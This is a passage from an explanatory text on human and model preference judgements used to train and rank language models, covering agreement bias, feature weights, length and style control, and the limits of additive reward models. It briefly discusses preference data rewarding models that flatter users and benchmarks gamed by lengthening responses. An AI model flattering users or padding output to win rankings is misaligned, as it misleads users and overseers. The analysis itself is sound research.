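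The ranking needs some care. GPT-4 scored agreement with stated views and agreement with implied views separately, and because the two weights were hard to tell apart, Sharma and colleagues reported their combined effect. That is a sensible way to handle overlap, but it compares the sum of two weights with the single weights of features such as friendliness and politeness. The questions also asked GPT-4 about the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs" together, so agreement includes things judges are right to reward, such as giving a vegetarian recipe to a user who asked for one.

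*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated warranted agreement from flattery. A language model graded whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response endorsed it, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. The researchers calculated how often the preferred response was the more agreeable of the two, minus how often it was the less agreeable. They used HH-RLHF, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries.

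| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that annotators generally prefer flattery. This seems right for HH-RLHF, the dataset behind the 2023 finding, where the margin was largest for claims that deserved agreement. The conclusion seems weaker for Chatbot Arena, whose users favoured agreement most strongly on moral claims that the grader considered invalid. The margins also don't control for other features, so some of the preference for agreeable responses may be a preference for longer or friendlier ones.

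Judges may also choose a flattering response because they don't know it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and, for each, asked crowdworkers to choose between a persuasive response that endorsed it and one that explained the mistake. The workers could not look anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

### Errors that judges notice

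The same problem affects any weight on factuality. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A different group recorded whether each text contained any of ten types of error, including factual mistakes, repetition, irrelevance and refusal to answer a reasonable request. The researchers fitted the overall ratings with lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty. The features are properties of single texts, not differences between paired texts.

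Hosking and colleagues found that refusing to answer lowered overall ratings most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the material in the prompt had much smaller weights, and the researchers concluded that a single overall rating under-represents both.

Four of the ten errors received zero weight. Each occurred in less than 1% of the texts, and Hosking and colleagues attribute the zeros to this rarity. If the features are unrelated, the usual form of lasso sets a weight to zero when the size of the covariance between the feature and the rating is below the penalty strength. For an error that affects a share p of texts and lowers the rating by d points, that size is p(1 − p)d. If p is 1% and d is one point, this is 0.0099, just under the penalty strength of 0.01 that the researchers used. A zero weight for harmful content therefore does not mean that people tolerated it.

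The small weight on factuality could mean that people cared little about mistakes or that they missed them. A second experiment at least partly supports the latter explanation. The researchers instructed language models to write in either an assertive or a cautious tone, and checked a subset of the texts for factual errors themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts. Overall quality ratings correlated with assertiveness ratings at 0.68.

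Crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Random error in a feature shrinks its weight, so factuality would have looked less important than refusal even if people cared equally about both. The study is good evidence that ratings don't penalise factual errors enough, but weaker evidence about how much people value accuracy.

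### Features that nobody chose in advance

Researchers who list the features themselves can test only the ideas on their list. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead extracted the features from the data. They converted each response to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other within each pair. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32 features on these differences, and about four features were active for any one pair. GPT-5 wrote a description of each feature from five pairs that strongly activated it. A smaller model then used the description to judge which response in other pairs had more of the feature, and the researchers kept a description only if these judgements matched the feature's activity.

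Finally, Movva and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each feature that also included the difference in word count. They converted each feature's weight into the average change in predicted win rate when the feature favours one response instead of the other, with the length difference held fixed. The table gives some of their results for five datasets.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
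|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
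| Reddit (SHP) | Uses informal language or slang | +7% |

Preferences conflict across the datasets. HH-RLHF annotators preferred responses that deflected violent or illegal requests, while Chatbot Arena users voted heavily against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF.

The negative weight on sustainability shows how much a weight depends on the prompts. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the weight, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A preference model trained on these data could learn to mark down the topic everywhere, including in answers to questions about it.

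The features predicted choices with an average ROC-AUC of 0.672 across the seven datasets, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned preference model. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of the written explanations that some annotators gave for their choices matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to register correctness, so the results are little evidence of how much people value a right answer over a wrong one.

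Movva and colleagues also used a weight to repair a dataset. They reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs where the refusal feature was most active. A preference model trained on the original votes picked the safe response in 8.9% of the safety tests in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. Training on the changed votes raised the score to 46.2% and hardly changed results on the other tests.

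### People and model judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and the same regression can compare the models' preferences with people's. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM and collected judgements from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used the method of Movva and colleagues to obtain 18 features with reliable descriptions, then fitted a separate regression for each kind of judge.

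The models agreed with people on about 70% of pairs and with one another on about 82%. The effect of fulfilling harmful or inappropriate requests on win rate was about six points lower when Claude or GPT-5.1 judged than when people did. All three models favoured responses that emphasised concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, whereas people preferred flexible responses that accepted uncertainty. Replacing human annotators with model judges will therefore shift the fitted weights in particular directions, and more data from the same judges cannot correct this.

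The features predicted the models' judgements with a ROC-AUC of only 0.61 to 0.66. A neural network trained on those judgements reached 0.81 to 0.84, so the weights leave out much of what determined the models' choices.

Wedgwood and colleagues also studied advice from two Reddit forums, one on legal questions and one on academic questions. They report that people valued legal advice to take matters into one's own hands, such as filing a lawsuit, more than GPT-5.1 did. They also report that GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users only about 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Either GPT-5.1's preferences were systematically opposed to the users' or something went wrong with the labels. Until someone checks this, the Reddit comparison deserves less trust than the main one.

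### What people say they want

Chen and colleagues also compared the PRISM participants' stated priorities with weights fitted to their ratings. They measured 12 features in 29,347 responses, using word counts, phrase lists and similar automated methods rather than a language model's judgement. They subtracted each conversation's average before fitting a linear regression to the ratings. This cancels anything the responses in a conversation share, just as taking the difference between two responses does in a paired comparison.

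Length had the largest weight. A response one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation scored 5.56 points higher out of 100. Similarity in meaning to the prompt raised the score by 3.69 points and lists and headings by 1.93, while refusals and disclaimers about being an AI lowered it by 2.14. A linear model of this kind, fitted to other participants, ranked 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly.

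To test whether people reward what they say they value, the researchers let the weight on each attribute vary with its stated importance:

weight of attribute k for person i = βₖ + γₖSᵢₖ

Here Sᵢₖ is how far person i's importance rating for attribute k lies above that person's average rating, in standard deviations of their own seven ratings. If γₖ is positive, people who give the attribute higher priority also reward it more. The table shows the average of the seven γ values for each of three ways of measuring the attributes, with all three included in one regression.

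| Measure of the attribute | Average γ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text stand-in | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Composite of all 12 features | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Profile of the model that wrote the response | 0.85 | 0.23 |

These numbers are differences in rating points, not correlations. A value of 0.85 means that someone who rates an attribute one standard deviation above their own average gives it a weight 0.85 points larger.

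The text-based proxy for factuality counts numbers and capitalised words. The composite weights all 12 features by how well they predict people's perception of the attribute, so length can contribute to perceived factuality. The profile uses only other participants' opinions of the model, not the text of the response.

The stand-ins probably did badly because most of them were barely related to what people perceived. The count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no association with perceived factuality (0.01), less than length did (0.09).

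Chen and colleagues tested whether the profiles worked simply because people like good models. When they paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average γ fell to −0.06, from 0.93 when they analysed the profiles alone. Still, the profiles average many people's opinions and so contain less random error than the composites. This may explain part of their advantage, which could also be due to chance. Prompted extractors such as GPT-4 judge an attribute by overall impression, so they are probably closer to the profiles than to word counts, but the study did not include one.

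### Holding length and style fixed

A regression can also remove the influence of a feature that its users consider a nuisance. Movva and colleagues and Wedgwood and colleagues included length for this reason, and benchmark operators do the same when they rank language models. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, with one strength s for each language model, and add a term for length:

P(model i's response preferred to model j's) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ + γx)

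Here x is the length of i's response minus the length of j's, in standard deviations. The fit estimates γ and the strengths together, which is possible because length differences vary from prompt to prompt. The operator then ranks the models by strength alone, which predicts how they would rank if all responses to a prompt were equally long.

In an invented example, model P's responses are typically one standard deviation longer than model Q's, the weight on length, γ, is 0.5, and P's strength is 0.1 lower than Q's. At their typical lengths, the log-odds for P are −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4, so P has a predicted win rate of 60% and ranks above Q. At equal length, the log-odds are −0.1, so P's predicted win rate falls to 48% and Q ranks above P.

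AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which a language model compares each system's responses with those of a baseline, introduced a length-controlled win rate in 2024. The calculation passes the length difference through a flattening curve, which limits the effect of extreme differences, and adds a term for the difficulty of each instruction. Telling one model to be verbose instead of concise raised its ordinary win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

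Chatbot Arena's operators added style control the same year, with terms for length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B moved up the ranking, while the smaller GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini moved down. The site, since renamed LMArena, made the style-controlled ranking its default in 2025.

Correcting votes can change a ranking as much as adding a control. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the Arena ratings using the votes on refusals that they had reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A 112-point lead corresponds to winning about 66% of comparisons.

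Researchers don't agree on which features to hold fixed. The two studies that used sparse autoencoders controlled for length but reported formatting as a preference. The 19-point advantage for headings, lists and bold text on Chatbot Arena remained after the length control, so a model would still score higher for formatting on a benchmark that controls only for length.

### Whether style belongs to quality

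Longer answers can contain more information, and headings can make instructions easier to follow. Calling length a nuisance assumes that people would be no better off with the longer answer. If a model writes longer answers because it explains more, controlling for length removes part of the credit for explaining.

For some PRISM participants, length was part of what made an answer good. Chen and colleagues detected at least one request for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. On formatting, Movva and colleagues similarly estimate that 18% of Community Alignment annotators preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, although most preferred lists.

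Other evidence suggests that the raw weight on length is too large. When participants later compared two responses from the same model, one standard deviation of length was worth 1.84 points instead of 5.56. Length is also easy to change. In the AlpacaEval experiment, changing one instruction raised the model's win rate by 41 points without improving its abilities.

Someone choosing a chatbot for the public should look at the ranking without length control, because the chatbot's users will see its responses at their full length. A developer who uses the ranking as a target needs the control more, because without it the easiest way to raise a model's rank is to make its responses longer. Both should be cautious when two models' responses almost never have the same length, since the controlled ranking then depends on the assumed shape of the length term. The control also can't separate useful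 length from padding. That would take an experiment in which judges compare long answers with versions that leave out the padding.

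## What a weighted sum assumes about quality

Whether an extra paragraph is useful or padding depends on the rest of the answer. A weighted sum can't take this into account, because it gives length the same weight in every answer. This limitation would remain even with unlimited judgements and an extractor that never made mistakes.

### Four separate assumptions

A single set of fixed weights describes judges correctly only if four things are true of their preferences.

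| Assumption | Meaning | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line effects | Every extra mark on a feature adds the same amount | A second example helps more than a tenth |
| Additivity | The value of a gain on one feature doesn't depend on the other features | Detail helps only if the answer is correct |
| The same weights for every prompt | A feature matters equally whatever the user asked | Correctness matters more in mathematics than in poetry |
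| Unlimited compensation | A large enough gain on one feature makes good any loss on another | No amount of detail excuses dangerous advice |

These assumptions can fail separately. If each extra example in an answer is worth half as much as the one before, the straight-line assumption fails. Compensation is also limited, because all the examples together can never be worth more than twice the first. But the preferences are still additive if an example is worth the same in a correct answer as in a wrong one.

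Suppose that quality is correctness multiplied by detail. With correctness held fixed, each extra mark for detail adds the same amount to quality, so the effect is linear. That amount depends on correctness, so the rule isn't additive. Compensation is still possible, since a response that loses three quarters of its correctness can recover by having four times the detail.

How much a developer has to change depends on which assumption fails. If only the straight-line assumption fails, an additive model with curved terms is enough, and an overseer can read a curve almost as easily as a weight. If only the weights vary between prompts, the developer can add products of prompt properties and feature scores, and the model is still a weighted sum for any one prompt. If additivity fails, the model is harder to repair, because no single weight or curve describes a feature's effect.

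### Buying back a factual error

Using GPT-3.5 as the extractor, Go and colleagues published weights of 0.187 for factuality and 0.235 for sufficient detail. A response that loses one standard deviation of factuality can therefore compensate with 0.187 / 0.235 = 0.80 standard deviations of extra detail. In marks out of ten, a gain of about 1.6 marks for detail offsets a loss of 3.5 marks for factuality.

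A weighted sum trades factuality against detail at the same rate however bad the error is. A fall in factuality from 10 to 1 lowers the log-odds of being preferred by about 0.47, and each extra mark for detail raises them by about 0.116, so four extra marks for detail make up for the worst possible factuality score. If two responses differed only in this way, the model would predict that judges split almost evenly between them.

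The maximum score of 10 for detail does not limit such trades here, because the full range of detail is worth about 1.04, more than twice the full range of factuality.

These figures describe the fitted model. The judges may have been less forgiving of low factuality, since extractor errors and the overlap with helpfulness can both lower the weight on factuality. But whatever the judges think, a weighted sum always sets some rate at which gains in one feature offset losses in another. If the judges would never accept certain trade-offs, the fit can only increase the gain needed to offset the loss.

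### Preferential independence

A researcher can test whether preferences are additive without fitting a model. Judges first choose between two responses that are equally correct and equally readable but differ in detail. The researcher then changes the correctness and readability of both responses by the same amount and asks the judges to choose again. If no such change alters their preference, detail is preferentially independent of the other two features.

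The definition also covers groups of features. Judges might accept losing two marks for readability to gain three for detail when the answer is correct, but refuse the same trade when it is wrong. Detail and readability, as a group, would then depend on correctness, even if improving either one always improves an answer.

Any additive score satisfies preferential independence for every group of features. For example, if a score adds terms for correctness, detail and readability, two equally correct responses have the same correctness term. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so it can't affect which response has the higher total.

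The converse is much less obvious. The economist Gérard Debreu proved a version of it in 1960, and the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey independently developed the theory in a different mathematical form in 1964. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, brought the result to people who advise on practical decisions. Suppose that at least three features matter and that every group of them is preferentially independent of the rest. Then, under some technical conditions, there are functions v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on such that

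A is preferred to B exactly when v₁(A) + v₂(A) + v₃(A) + … > v₁(B) + v₂(B) + v₃(B) + …

The functions are unique up to a common change of unit and the choice of each function's zero point. Only pairs of features need checking, because if every pair is independent of the remaining features, every larger group is too.

The theorem guarantees that each feature contributes to the score through some curve, which need not be a straight line. Passing the test therefore supports an additive model but not constant weights. The theorem also assumes a form of compensation through its Archimedean condition, which requires that enough small steps on one feature match any step on another. A judge who always picks the safer response and uses quality only to break ties satisfies preferential independence, because the order of priority never changes. Yet if safety and quality both vary continuously, no additive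 score represents this judge's preferences.

The theorems describe a perfectly consistent judge. For noisy judges, a developer can apply the test to the majority's choice. Logistic regression has to match how often judges choose each response as well as which one they usually prefer.

### Why two features need a further condition

With only two features, preferential independence is a weak condition. It holds whenever a higher score on either feature always improves the answer, and many rules with this property are not additive. Kitch and Shah give a small example in their proofs. Below, its two criteria are correctness and detail, and the numbers show overall quality out of ten.

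| | Low detail | Medium detail | High detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low correctness | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Medium correctness | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| High correctness | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The numbers rise along every row and down every column, so both features are preferentially independent. Now suppose that an additive score gives the same order, with terms c for correctness and d for detail. Medium correctness with low detail (3) beats low correctness with medium detail (2), and high correctness with medium detail (8) beats medium correctness with high detail (7). So

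c(medium) + d(low) > c(low) + d(medium)

c(high) + d(medium) > c(medium) + d(high)

Adding these inequalities and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

c(high) + d(low) > c(low) + d(high)

But in the table, high correctness with low detail has a value of 4 and low correctness with high detail has a value of 6, which is the opposite order. No additive score can reproduce the table, even with nonlinear terms.

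The extra condition for two features, called double cancellation, is that the third comparison must agree with the first two. With three or more features, preferential independence for groups of features makes this condition unnecessary.

### A feature that helps some answers and harms others

Detail may improve a correct answer and make a wrong one worse, as in the blue sky example. A short proof shows that no weighted sum can represent this.

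A weighted sum gives detail the same weight, w, whether an answer is correct or wrong. If two answers differ only in detail, their scores differ by w times the difference in detail. When both answers are correct, judges prefer the more detailed one, so w must be positive. When both are wrong, judges prefer the less detailed one, which would require a negative w, so no single weight can fit both preferences.

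Curved terms can't fit both pairs, because the term for detail would have to be both higher and lower for the more detailed answer. Applying an increasing function to the total doesn't help either, since it leaves the order of the responses unchanged.

Logistic regression fits a single weight for detail even when the effect of detail depends on whether the answers are correct. Suppose the answers in each pair are either both correct or both wrong, and one scores one unit higher on detail. Judges choose the more detailed answer 73% of the time when both are correct and 27% of the time when both are wrong. The fitted weight then depends on how many pairs of each kind the dataset contains.

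| Share of pairs with two correct answers | How often the more detailed answer wins | Fitted weight on detail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | −0.57 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 95% | 71% | 0.89 |

With balanced data, the weight on detail is exactly zero, even though detail affects every choice the judges make. An overseer would naturally conclude from the weight that detail doesn't matter to them. Adding pairs with one correct and one wrong answer leaves the weight at zero if correct and wrong answers have the same spread of detail. Unlike the zero weight on jokes, this one doesn't come from disagreement between judges, so fitting separate weights for each judge would not reveal the effect of detail.

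Unbalanced data can be worse, because the weight on detail looks informative. When 80% of the pairs contain two correct answers, the model predicts that the more detailed of two wrong answers will win 64% of the time, but judges choose it only 27% of the time. This error affects wrong answers, where an overseer most needs a reliable score.

A developer can find this failure by fitting the weight on detail separately for correct and wrong answers, or by adding the product of correctness and detail as a feature. If correctness is scored as 0 or 1, the product gets a weight of 2 and detail gets a weight of −1, so an extra unit of detail raises the score of a correct answer by 1 and lowers the score of a wrong one by 1.

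### Saturation, weakest links and vetoes

Most departures from a weighted sum are less extreme than a change of sign. Under saturation, a feature matters less as its score rises. Kitch and Shah's analysis of Tripadvisor hotel reviews from 2019 probably shows this. They fitted a flexible function to the reviewers' ratings and varied one criterion at a time, holding the others at three stars. Raising a low score clearly changed the overall rating, especially for service, but going from four stars to five had almost no effect.

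An additive model can represent saturation with a curve that flattens, and a threshold with a curve that jumps at one point. But the hotel curves don't show that the ratings are additive. If guests judged a hotel by its worst aspect, improving the service beyond three stars would also make no difference while everything else stayed at three. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to redraw the curve with the other criteria at five stars and see whether it still flattened at the same place.

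Judging by the worst aspect is called the minimum rule, or Leontief utility in economics. An answer with 9 for correctness and 3 for clarity gets a 3, and raising its correctness to 10 changes nothing. A weighted sum can't reproduce these preferences even roughly. The minimum rule puts an answer scoring (5, 5) above both (9, 3) and (3, 9). For a sum with weights w₁ and w₂ to agree, it would need

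5w₁ + 5w₂ > 9w₁ + 3w₂ and 5w₁ + 5w₂ > 3w₁ + 9w₂

Adding the two gives 10(w₁ + w₂) > 12(w₁ + w₂), which is impossible if the weights are positive.

Safety often works as a veto, and a weighted sum can represent that veto when the other scores have an upper limit. In the blue sky example, the weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.15 on scores from 0 to 10 give a total of at most 8.5. If a developer adds a feature that is 1 for dangerous answers and 0 for all others, with a weight of −9, every safe answer scores higher than every dangerous one.

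A weight large enough to veto dangerous answers is hard to learn from data. If judges always reject the dangerous answer, the best-fitting weight is infinite, and the penalty that keeps it finite may leave it too small. With a weight of −3, a dangerous answer that scores four points higher on everything else combined has a 73% chance of being preferred over a safe one. A developer who wants a veto should impose it directly instead of relying on the model to learn it.

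A large weight also magnifies the extractor's mistakes, because a harmless answer wrongly marked as dangerous will lose to any answer that isn't marked that way. When every available answer is dangerous, the sum favours the most correct and detailed one, which for instructions on making a poison is also the most harmful. A separate rule that rejects all the answers avoids this.

### How people described choosing a kidney patient

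People's explanations of their own choices suggest which of these departures are common. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each participant discussed which facts about a patient were relevant, then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons, explaining their reasons aloud.

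The patients differed in up to six features: expected years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and past serious crimes. The first comparison required a trade-off between two features that the participant had called relevant. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone, and the researchers picked them because people in an earlier study had found them difficult and often changed their answers. Participants disagreed on both, with 14 of the 20 choosing the same patient in one and 12 in the other.

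Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or transformed a feature in some other nonlinear way. Keswani and colleagues count thresholds as a violation of additivity, but several of the rules participants described break a different assumption.

| What participants described | Assumption it breaks | What would represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Having dependents matters, but not how many | Straight-line effects | A feature that is 0 or 1 |
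| Time on the waiting list matters only from about five years | Straight-line effects | A curve with a threshold |
| Dependents matter only if they, or the patient, are young | Additivity | A feature that combines the two facts |
| A difference of two years on the waiting list is too small to count | One score for each patient | A rule that compares the two patients directly |

The first two rules are compatible with an additive model. The waiting-list threshold arose because the interviewers had told participants that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, so some treated a shorter wait as unimportant.

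Ignoring small differences is a more serious problem for a weighted sum, because whether a feature counts then depends on which two patients a person is comparing. This can produce cycles like those in Tversky's gambles, which no single score can represent. One participant, for example, compared years of life gained first and considered the number of dependents only if the years were close.

There is less evidence for interactions. Two participants linked the importance of dependents to age. Another reported putting more weight on waiting time in one comparison because the patients were more alike in other respects. Keswani and colleagues treat this as a change in the feature's importance, but a person with constant weights could report the same thing, because a given difference in waiting time has more influence on the outcome when the other differences are smaller.

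At the end of the interviews, participants rated how well five strategies matched their own thinking. Many chose the one that assigned weights to features and compared the totals, though they could rank the features only roughly and couldn't give exact weights. So the interviews don't show that people reject weighted sums, but they give good reason to doubt that each feature's effect is linear and some reason to doubt additivity. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately made the moral choices hard. People may also not follow the rules they state, and someone judging chatbot answers, who spends less time on each choice, might use a simpler rule.

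### Putting the nonlinearity into the features

The standard defense of linear models is that one can keep the weighted sum and change the features. Shi and Knox (2026) take this position for reinforcement learning in general in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. They cite Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who argued in a 2000 paper that linear rewards are usually sufficient because the features can capture any nonlinearity.

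The reply works for single features. A developer can replace the number of dependents with a yes-or-no score, or the number of examples with its logarithm, and then fit constant weights. It can also work for a feature whose effect changes sign. Shi and Knox recommend asking why each objective matters until only fundamental ones remain, so that "avoid tolls" and "take fuel efficient routes" both become "minimise cost". If we ask the same about detail, people presumably value it because it gives them more true information, and dislike it in a wrong answer because it gives them more false information.

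Suppose the extractor counts true and false statements separately, with weights of 0.3 and −0.5. Expanding a correct answer from two true statements to six then adds 1.2 to its score, while expanding a wrong answer from one false statement to four subtracts 1.5. This removes the contradiction even though both weights are constant.

This solution requires the developer to know about the interaction before choosing the features. It also makes the extractor's task harder. The extractor used to score detail without considering whether the answer was true, and now it has to check every statement. Part of combining correctness and detail now happens in the extractor, where an overseer can't read the rule, instead of in the aggregator, where they can.

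If the reply allows any new feature, the linear assumption becomes empty, because a single feature called "overall quality" turns any preference into a weighted sum with one weight. The helpfulness feature of Go and colleagues comes close to this. The important question is whether the new features are still simple enough for a person to check. Counts of true and false statements probably are, if the extractor lists the statements.

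Fitting a linear model to a set of features also doesn't test whether the features were chosen well. Shi and Knox find the weights by asking an evaluator to compare pairs of invented outcomes. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the method picks each new question so that no answer can contradict the earlier ones. The number of questions grows only roughly in proportion to the number of features. But each question is specified by the difference between two outcomes, so the method has no reason to ask about the same difference in detail twice, once with correct answers and once with wrong ones. An evaluator whose preference for detail reversed between the two cases would never get the chance to show it. The answers are consistent because of how the questions are chosen, so their consistency is not evidence that the evaluator's preferences are linear.

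### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Some interactions exist only because of the scale on which somebody measured the features or the outcome. Suppose again that quality is correctness times detail. Raising detail from 2 to 4 adds 16 to the product if correctness is 8, and only 4 if correctness is 2. But the logarithm of a product is a sum:

log(correctness × detail) = log(correctness) + log(detail)

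On this scale, going from 2 to 4 adds 0.69 in both cases, so the interaction disappears. It also disappears for a more general rule that economists call Cobb–Douglas utility, in which each score is raised to a power before multiplying, and the powers become the weights. A developer has to take logarithms of the original marks, because standardised scores can be negative. The marks also can't include zero, which has no logarithm, so a scale from 1 to 10 works.

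The two scales rank responses in the same order, so best-of-n sampling picks the same response with either. But they predict different probabilities, and pairwise judgements can show which is right. If judges prefer the more detailed answer equally often at high and low correctness, a weighted sum of logarithms fits their log-odds. If they are much more decisive when both answers are correct, an interaction remains on the log-odds scale, and a logistic regression on logarithms will misestimate how close the choices are.

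Rescaling the outcome can also remove an interaction. The funder who wanted proposals to be both feasible and novel was counting the conditions each proposal met and approving it if the count was two, which is a sum followed by a cut-off. The weights in that example were unequal because the fitted model had no cut-off. A preference model can include one, but its loss is then no longer guaranteed to be convex.

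No order-preserving change of scale can turn the minimum rule into a sum. The rule ranks (1, 3) and (1, 9) equally, so an additive score would need to give 3 and 9 the same value on the second feature. But the rule also ranks (9, 9) above (9, 3), so the score would need to give 9 a higher value than 3 on that same feature.

The conflict involves only ties, though, and on a scale with few levels an additive model can match the rule in every other case. If each feature with score f contributes −2⁻ᶠ, the total ranks pairs of whole-number scores from 1 to 10 by their minimum, except that it breaks some ties. The curve has to be extremely steep, with the step from 1 to 2 worth 256 times the step from 9 to 10.

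Such a steep curve doesn't fit noisy choices. If we scale it so that raising one score from 1 to 2 gives a 95% chance of being preferred, the model gives (10, 10) only a 50.6% chance against (9, 9). It also gives (1, 9) an 81% chance against (1, 3), although a judge following the minimum rule would be indifferent between them. Logistic regression therefore can't reproduce the judgements, even though an additive model can imitate the ranking.

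The clearest case of an interaction that no rescaling removes is a change of sign, where the effect of one quality reverses depending on whether the answer is correct. Rescaling can stretch or compress the distance between two responses, but it can't reverse their order for wrong answers while keeping it for correct ones. To represent that reversal, a model needs a feature or term that depends on both qualities.

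### How bad the worst case is

Kitch and Shah prove two general results about how far these models can fall short. They assume only that ratings lie between 0 and 1, that every combination of criterion scores is equally common, and that raising a criterion's score never lowers the overall rating. The last assumption rules out criteria whose effect changes sign.

Their Proposition 4.1 covers a broad class of models in which each criterion can have its own increasing curve, the model can include products of these curves, and an increasing function can rescale the total. According to the proposition, whenever there are two or more criteria, each with at least four levels, there is a preference rule for which even the best model in the class has a mean squared error above a fixed constant. This error is bias, so more data can't remove it.

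The proof uses a four-by-four table like the three-by-three table above. Kitch and Shah show that no model in the class can satisfy a certain set of inequalities between its entries, so any fitted model must reverse or tie at least one pair of entries whose true values differ by 1/12 or more. The squared error is smallest when both entries move by 1/24, which gives 2 × (1/24)² = 1/288 in each copy of the table. They then build larger tables from many copies so that the error doesn't shrink toward zero as the number of levels grows.

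Proposition 4.2 concerns ranking by additive models without product terms. If each criterion has at least three levels, there is a preference rule for which every such model puts a fixed share of all pairs in the wrong order, counting a tie as half an error. The proof uses copies of the three-by-three table, with tiny differences added so that no two entries are equal.

Kitch and Shah call these errors as bad as random guessing "up to constant factors", but the constants make a large difference. The proof of Proposition 4.1 guarantees a mean squared error of at least 1/18,432, or a typical error of about 0.007 on the scale from 0 to 1. Always guessing 0.5 would give a mean squared error of up to 0.25, more than 4,000 times as much. For Proposition 4.2, the proof guarantees that at least about 1 in 81 pairs are misordered when the number of levels is a multiple of three, while random guessing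 misorders half of them.

The failure can be mild, even in the three-by-three table. If low, medium and high correctness contribute 0, 1 and 3.5, and low, medium and high detail contribute 0, 3 and 4.5, the additive score puts 35 of the 36 pairs in the right order. It wrongly ranks low correctness with medium detail above medium correctness with low detail, but these two combinations are next to each other in the true order.

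The constants are lower bounds, so other preference rules may cause much larger errors. The propositions prove that such rules exist, but not that any real group of judges follows one. Finding out how far real judgements depart from additivity requires data.

Proposition 4.1 also covers only some models with interactions, those that combine two criteria by multiplying one curve by another. A model that stores a separate value for every combination of two scores could exactly reproduce the four-by-four table. It could do the same for the larger examples in the proof, because those examples depend on only two criteria, however many others there are.

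## How much interactions matter in real judgements

The examples so far show that a weighted sum can't represent some preferences, but they don't show how common those preferences are. The evidence seems to conflict. Psychologists found in the 1970s that crude sums predict well, and adding interactions made almost no improvement in a large 2026 study. Another 2026 study found that conference reviewers don't combine their scores by a weighted sum.

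### Why crude sums predict well

The psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan argued in 1974 that linear models predict well when each feature pushes the outcome in a consistent direction and the measurements contain error. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) presented evidence that even "improper" linear models, whose weights aren't chosen to fit the outcome as closely as possible, beat expert intuition at predicting numerical outcomes. He described equal weights as "quite robust".

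One simple rule predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, reports that all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued. The rule therefore classified 40 of 42 couples correctly with no fitted weights, although this is a small sample.

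Equal weights do well partly because good qualities tend to occur together. The table shows how closely an equally weighted sum agrees with one that uses the weights from the blue sky example (0.5 for correctness, 0.2 for detail and 0.15 for readability), assuming that all three scores vary equally.

| Correlation between each pair of features | Correlation between the two sums |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
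| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 |

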